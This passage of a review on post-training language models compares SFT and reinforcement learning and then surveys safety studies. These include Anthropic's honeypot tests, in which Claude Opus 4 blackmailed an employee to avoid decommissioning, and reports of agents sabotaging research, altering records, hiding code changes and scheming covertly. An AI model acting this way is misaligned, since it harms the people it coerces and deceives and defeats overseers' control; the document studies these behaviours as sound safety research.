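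Other methods combine SFT and reinforcement learning in different ways. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on problems the model has failed to solve. HPT uses SFT on a problem if every attempt at it fails and GRPO otherwise. SRFT and CHORD add an SFT loss to the reinforcement learning loss and adjust its weight during training.

Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a demonstration and lets it write the rest. This can make a correct answer much easier to find. In the earlier worst case of a 20-token answer with ten options per token, a model given the first 18 tokens needs about 100 attempts instead of $10^{20}$.

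*Probing to Refine* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses an SFT loss within GRPO to train small models on a teacher's reasoning. The student first answers several questions that test its understanding of a problem, with an SFT loss on each answer, and then earns a reward for solving the problem. Across 12 datasets, the method beat the best earlier distillation methods by an average of 6%. It also used new training questions and an extra reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the mixed update.

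### The sequence with a corrected baseline

Many papers on mixed updates reported better results than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin and colleagues found that software bugs had weakened the SFT in several of those comparisons.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. To save memory, training software often splits a batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the parameters. When DeepSpeed kept the optimizer's data in ordinary memory instead of on the graphics chips, only the first piece's gradient reached the optimizer. With eight equal pieces, seven eighths of the examples would have no effect on the model.

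A second bug, in the training package OpenRLHF, gave each piece equal weight regardless of how many answer tokens it contained. If one piece had 100 answer tokens and another had 900, each answer token in the first counted nine times as much as one in the second.

Fixing both bugs raised SFT's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.0%, and fixing only the DeepSpeed bug raised it to 53.4%. A separate implementation reached 53.8%. The mixed methods didn't use DeepSpeed, so that bug affected only the baseline they were compared with. SRFT's baseline had a different problem. Its learning rate was a tenth of what the other papers used, and correcting it raised the baseline's score by 5.5 points.

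Limozin and colleagues then compared the corrected sequence with five mixed methods. All used about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and a verifiable reward:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2% | 52.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then 50 steps of GRPO | 55.6% | 59.2% | – |
| SFT, then 500 steps of GRPO | 57.0% | 59.9% | 43.7% |
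| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% | 14.4% |
| ReLIFT | 48.8% | 59.5% | 15.6% |
| SRFT | 53.2% | 62.5% | 16.2% |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8% | 58.4% | 17.0% |
| HPT | 52.7% | 59.0% | 21.5% |

Most of the mixed methods' scores come from the papers that introduced them. Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY and ReLIFT to get both methods' scores on Llama and ReLIFT's mathematics score on Qwen. They averaged three complete runs for the sequence but ran each mixed method only once.

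The full sequence had more training than the mixed methods because it had an SFT stage as well as 500 steps of GRPO. The version with 50 steps of GRPO is a better test of efficiency. It used an estimated $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ operations, compared with $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ for LUFFY and $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ for ReLIFT, and still scored higher than both in mathematics. Limozin and colleagues give no compute figures for the other three methods. They also raised the learning rate fivefold for the short version, and a similar adjustment might have let the mixed methods finish sooner.

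On Llama, whose pretraining contained less mathematics, SFT alone beat every mixed method by at least 12 points. After SFT, the model began GRPO with a training reward of about 60%, while LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never exceeded 30%. A few demonstrations among many failed attempts apparently taught this model too slowly, whereas a separate SFT stage could teach it the basics before it had to find answers on its own. The size of the gap is less certain for SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT, because their papers used a simpler prompt format for Llama.

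However, SRFT scored 2.6 points higher than the sequence on the science and general knowledge tests. SFT alone did particularly badly on the science test GPQA, scoring 24.6%, about the same as guessing among four options. GRPO on mathematics then raised this score to 40.6%.

These results also don't contradict the finding that SFT can leave a model with a worse final score than reinforcement learning alone, because Limozin and colleagues compared different ways of using the same demonstrations, and their main comparison has no run without demonstrations. But the DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024 and could have affected anyone who used the same memory setting, including through the popular packages TRL and Llama-Factory. Studies that report poor results from SFT under those conditions need to be rerun.

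Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training*, also found that SFT followed by reinforcement learning beat methods that run the two together. They attribute this to a large SFT stage that raises the model's starting performance and leaves reinforcement learning plenty of room to improve it.

Results for models that process images are less favourable to combining SFT with reinforcement learning. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* reports that SFT helped with difficult questions but made answers wordier and hurt performance on simple questions, while reinforcement learning favoured shorter answers and generalised better. According to Niu and colleagues, that study ran the two stages in sequence, alternated them and blended them progressively, and found no synergy.

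The evidence against mixed updates comes from methods that all used verifiable rewards and were meant to replace an initial SFT stage. PPO-ptx instead started from an SFT model, used a preference reward, and mixed in text to protect existing abilities. Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed update might also improve a properly trained SFT model, but none of the papers they examined reports testing this.

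## Effects on values, safety and variety of answers

A model's score in mathematics doesn't show whether it would deceive someone to reach a goal, whether it still declines harmful requests after further training, or whether it gives every user much the same answer. Few developers publish experiments on how the early stages of training affect these behaviors, and some of those who do are studying their own products. Anthropic, for example, published an unusually detailed account of its Claude models in May 2026.

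### Anthropic's tests of misconduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. The model fails if it threatens to reveal the affair unless Kyle backs down. Researchers call such a test a honeypot because it offers a tempting way to misbehave. Anthropic's other honeypots offer chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

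Kutasov and colleagues now think this conduct arose largely because Anthropic's later training failed to remove what the model had learned in pretraining, rather than because later training accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude 4's training on good conduct was RLHF on ordinary chats without tools. Faced with a honeypot, the model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. When Anthropic ran a small version of its later training on a smaller model, misconduct fell only slightly before levelling off.

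Anthropic could intervene at three stages. The first is continued next-token prediction on synthetic documents, which a language model writes to resemble web pages or fiction. The second is SFT on conversations, some of which involve tools. The third is reinforcement learning.

### Filtering answers for good conduct

Anthropic's first attempt was close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, the researchers sampled answers to them, and a language model judge removed the answers that showed misconduct. SFT on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate on the honeypots only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising appropriate conduct in such situations.

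They then sampled answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, the developer's text that comes before a conversation, and removed those instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The model now discussed its ethical obligations more often, instead of simply passing over the chance to misbehave. After these answers went through the same check for misconduct, SFT on them cut the rate to about 3%. This method, called context distillation, was also used for Anthropic's first assistant and in Llama 2's safety training.

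| SFT data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Honeypot answers, filtered for good conduct | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypot answers with ethical reasons, also filtered | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting step | – | 19% |

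The amount of data doesn't explain the drop from 15% to 3%, since Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the tests with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset. But the instructions may have changed more than just the reasons, because they also asked for deference and openness, which could have helped by themselves.

The filter might achieve so little because it treats all good conduct alike. Suppose that 22% of a model's answers show misconduct, 74% show good conduct without ethical reasons, and 4% show good conduct with them. Removing the misconduct raises the last two shares to 95% and 5%, so the answers with ethical reasons, from which the model learns most, are still rare. Changing the system prompt can make them the majority before any filtering.

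Rejection sampling could also favour those answers if the scorer rated them above the others. If they made up 4% of samples, a batch of 16 would contain at least one 48% of the time. But if a preference model doesn't score good reasoning above bad in these situations, drawing more samples won't help, and reinforcement learning against that model would have the same problem.

The filter alone can't explain the 15% result, because the answers it kept showed no misconduct. As with Acikgoz and colleagues' mathematics teacher, the model either didn't fit the selected answers closely or didn't apply what it had learned to new cases. Ethical reasons may help because they apply to situations that the examples don't cover.

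The advice dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, supports this idea. In one conversation, a user who protects a power grid from hackers asks how far automatic defences should be able to act without human approval. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot answers. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%. Unlike selection, rewriting can produce answers that the model would rarely sample, an advantage that Constitutional AI's supervised stage also relied on.

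Training on near-copies of a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods, in situations far from the honeypot training. The model trained on the advice dataset did better than the honeypot-trained models on a broader automated assessment, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the honeypot score. Anthropic later published case studies of other failures in simulated work, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

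### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the safety training of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. OpenAI started with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, sampled reasoning and answers, and then removed the policy from the prompt. A reward model with access to the policy filtered the results, and SFT on the remaining examples taught the model to recall the policy and reason about it. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with a preference reward from the same reward model.

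In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple letter-substitution code to disguise a request for a way to take payments that the police can't trace to them. The model decodes the request, works out which part of the policy applies and refuses. A base model would hardly ever produce reasoning like this unprompted, which is a good argument for SFT here. One weakness is that an error in how the reward model interprets the policy would affect both SFT and reinforcement learning.

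OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards better than GPT-4o and other companies' models, while refusing fewer harmless requests. The models also differ in much besides safety training, so these results don't show how much SFT or reinforcement learning contributed. An outside study, *Beyond SFT* (2025), reports that SFT made reasoning models safer only inconsistently and that reinforcement learning produced stronger gains. Another, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained with deliberative alignment to the base model, much as Anthropic did for blackmail.

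### The same examples, different values

Example answers often fit more than one set of values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on synthetic documents about a different specification of its values. Both specifications prescribed the same tastes, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies then went through SFT on the same conversations about cheese.

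The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations couldn't have caused the difference, since they were identical for both copies. The documents had less effect alone than when combined with the conversations.

Li and colleagues then used the method on agentic misconduct, in tests where a company's email agent discovers that it may lose its job to another model. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of termination can distort judgement. The SFT data contained only short conversations, with no tools. For comparison, they trained other copies with an imitation of deliberative alignment's SFT stage, without its reinforcement learning:

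| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of misconduct | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on answers with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

These are averages over four training runs. The documents added 41 million tokens of training. Without them, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many SFT examples to do as well. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many when the examples had no written reasoning, and 10 times as many when they did. With up to 80,000 examples, SFT with reasoning alone did as well as the method with documents on Qwen3-32B, and both brought misconduct close to zero. The documents are therefore most useful when good examples are scarce, at least on tests this easy.

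The content of the specification also mattered. After training on a list of bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B twisted its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules in a specification of the same length lowered it to 2%. The corresponding rates for Qwen3-32B were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit from training Claude on documents. A large set of documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of this material targeted blackmail. Rewriting the documents as chats taught the constitution's contents less well. Their explanation is that models learn facts mainly from documents in pretraining, so training on chats in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach a model to make things up.

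The two projects aren't fully independent, because Kutasov and Price worked on both. But Li and colleagues used open models and released their code, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. Li's team didn't follow SFT with reinforcement learning, which could in principle have erased the differences.

### Whether the differences survive reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a model of the size of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest class. They prepared four versions and ran reinforcement learning on each, using training tasks about avoiding harm:

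| Documents first | SFT data |
|---|---|
| None | General chats and tool use, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless tasks |
| About the constitution | The same general data |
| About the constitution | High-quality examples of avoiding harm |
| About the constitution | High-quality answers about the model's own values and beliefs |

The reward was presumably closer to a preference reward than to a verifiable one. Throughout the run, the researchers measured misconduct in honeypots, knowledge of and adherence to the constitution, and behaviour in the broader automated assessment. Anthropic reports that the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead on all three measures, in admirable behaviour as well as in the absence of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues go further and conclude that the documents and good SFT data interact positively with reinforcement learning.

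This is the most direct evidence that early training can affect a model's values after reinforcement learning. The first two versions had the same SFT data, so the documents explain the gap between them. The last three had the same kind of documents, so any gap among them comes from SFT. But no version had high-quality SFT data without documents, so the experiment can't show how well SFT's effect would last by itself or how the effects of SFT and the documents combine.

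The test was also fairly easy, because the reinforcement learning rewarded the same kind of conduct that the early stages had taught. A long reinforcement learning run that rewards only finished code might preserve less of that conduct. According to a summary of *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, SFT and reinforcement learning greatly reduced covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but later training for capability eroded the gains. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

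Reinforcement learning can also improve values broadly, which weakens the case for relying on the early stages. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. Each conversation had written criteria for a good answer. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model trained from the same starting point with the same compute, and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher.

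In another run, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for that 5%, and the model still improved on tests of deception and of cheating in code. The model trained on the full set of traits also held up better when they later fine-tuned it on unsafe medical answers. They didn't vary the SFT stage, so the results don't show whether a model with better SFT would have gained less. It might have, if both stages train the same behavior.

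Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that the range of situations in reinforcement learning also matters. When they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of their chat tasks, without changing the users' requests, the model's behavior in the honeypots improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were never useful.

### Side effects of training on ordinary tasks

Training can also change a model's conduct when nobody intends it to. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, started with four chat models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters that had already been through alignment training. They trained each one further on mathematics and, separately, on programming, using either SFT or GRPO with a verifiable reward. They then measured 15 aspects of conduct, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, flattery, bias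 and willingness to accept shutdown. With four models, that gives 60 comparisons, each averaged over the two subjects:

| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Comparisons with a clear change | 18 | 3 |
| Comparisons with no change beyond 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

Under SFT, 28 of the 60 measures improved and 30 worsened. The changes ranged from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18, and a developer training a model on mathematics would not normally check for them. Safety, factual accuracy and the measures of willingness to stay under human control were among the most affected. The three clear changes under GRPO were all in Llama 3.1 8B, which became better at refusing disguised harmful requests but made up more information.

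Stopping SFT early probably wouldn't prevent the damage. One model had lost 7.4 points on the instruction-following test IFEval by the first checkpoint and 11.8 by the end. Adding a KL penalty to SFT helped more. In tests on two of the models, the average change fell from 4.7 points without a penalty to 2.3 with the strongest penalty. The penalty also reduced some improvements.

The KL penalty also complicates the main comparison, because Elcock and colleagues report using one in GRPO but not in ordinary SFT. GRPO may cause more drift without it. However, SFT with the strongest penalty still changed behavior more than GRPO did, which suggests that the penalty doesn't fully explain the difference. GRPO also trains a model on its own answers, which may already reflect its earlier alignment training.

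Elcock and colleagues didn't test rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which uses the SFT loss on the model's own answers. It should do less harm than SFT on outside solutions if unfamiliar text causes most of the drift, and about as much if the loss itself is responsible. Their results are still evidence against putting a large, narrow SFT stage after preference training without checking the model's conduct again.

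For each of seven traits, they also measured the distance between the model's average internal activity on two contrasting sets of examples, such as flattering and honest replies. After SFT, this distance often shrank. Across checkpoints, changes in the distance correlated with changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations from 0.57 for coordination with other AIs to 0.95 for power-seeking. Developers might be able to use such measurements as an early warning, though the correlations come from a small set of models and training runs.

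### Variety and performance on unfamiliar requests

The main controlled comparison of variety under a preference reward is an older study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, then compared the SFT model, best-of-16 sampling from it and a PPO model that started from it. For general instructions, they used existing models built from the same LLaMA. They tested each method on requests like those in training and on unfamiliar ones, with GPT-4 judging each answer against a reference answer.

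Best-of-16 produced the best summaries and SFT the worst, on both Reddit posts and news articles, which the models hadn't trained on. All three methods did worse on news, by similar amounts. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, so Kirk and colleagues attribute best-of-16's decline to the SFT model that generated the candidates.

On general instructions, PPO beat best-of-16, and both beat SFT. PPO's advantage was largest on requests with several steps that build on one another, where its performance dropped much less than SFT's. Chatbot users often send requests unlike the training data, so this is a good reason not to stop at SFT. PPO's answers tended to be longer, which might explain some of its lead if GPT-4 favoured long answers.

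To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled $K = 16$ summaries for each of $M = 500$ posts and calculated two quantities:

$$V_{\text{same}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} D\big(\{y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,K}\}\big) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{different}} = D\big(\{y_{1,1},\,y_{2,1},\dots,y_{M,1}\}\big)$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th summary of post $i$, and $D$ measures how much the texts in a set differ. The first quantity is the variety among answers to the same prompt, and the second is the variety among answers to different prompts. For $D$, they used the number of distinct word sequences, the difference in meaning as measured by a language model, and how often sentences contradicted rather than implied one another.

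PPO's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's in wording and meaning, though a third measure of variety showed no meaningful difference. Across different posts, PPO's summaries were only slightly less varied than the SFT model's, while best-of-16 summaries were about as varied as the SFT model's or more so. A reward model therefore doesn't by itself push every answer towards one style, and something about PPO's training contributed to the lower variety of its summaries.

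Kirk and colleagues don't report how varied best-of-16's answers to a single post were. Measuring this would have taken 256 samples for every set of 16 answers. Their result for different posts doesn't show that rejection-sampling fine-tuning preserves variety, because they never trained a model on the selected summaries, and in theory repeated selection eventually concentrates a model on its top-scoring answers.

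Increasing the KL penalty lowered both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post, although one might expect a stronger penalty to restore some variety. With a very large penalty, the exact optimum of the penalised objective would be the SFT model, with all its variety, so PPO evidently did not reach that optimum. A developer who wants varied answers should measure variety directly instead of relying on the penalty.

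These results apply mainly to short texts. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in variety between the instruction-following models, perhaps because their measures suit single sentences better than long answers. The comparison also begins with the SFT model, so it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed. Dong and colleagues' entropy figures suggest SFT can remove a lot.

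*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measures variety after each step of a controlled training sequence, both in the model's next-token predictions and among its complete answers. SFT and training on a reward affected these two kinds of variety differently. For example, a model asked for a story about a rocket may give "big" and "huge" similar probabilities whenever it describes the rocket, yet tell the same story about a trip to the moon each time. Entropy over tokens would then stay high even though users got nearly identical answers.

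The SFT model may be the better choice for some purposes. Kirk and colleagues suggest it for writing stories, generating varied attacks to test another model's safety, and producing candidates for rejection sampling. A developer can sample those candidates from the SFT model and still give users a later model, but a reward model trained on the later model's answers may score the candidates less accurately.
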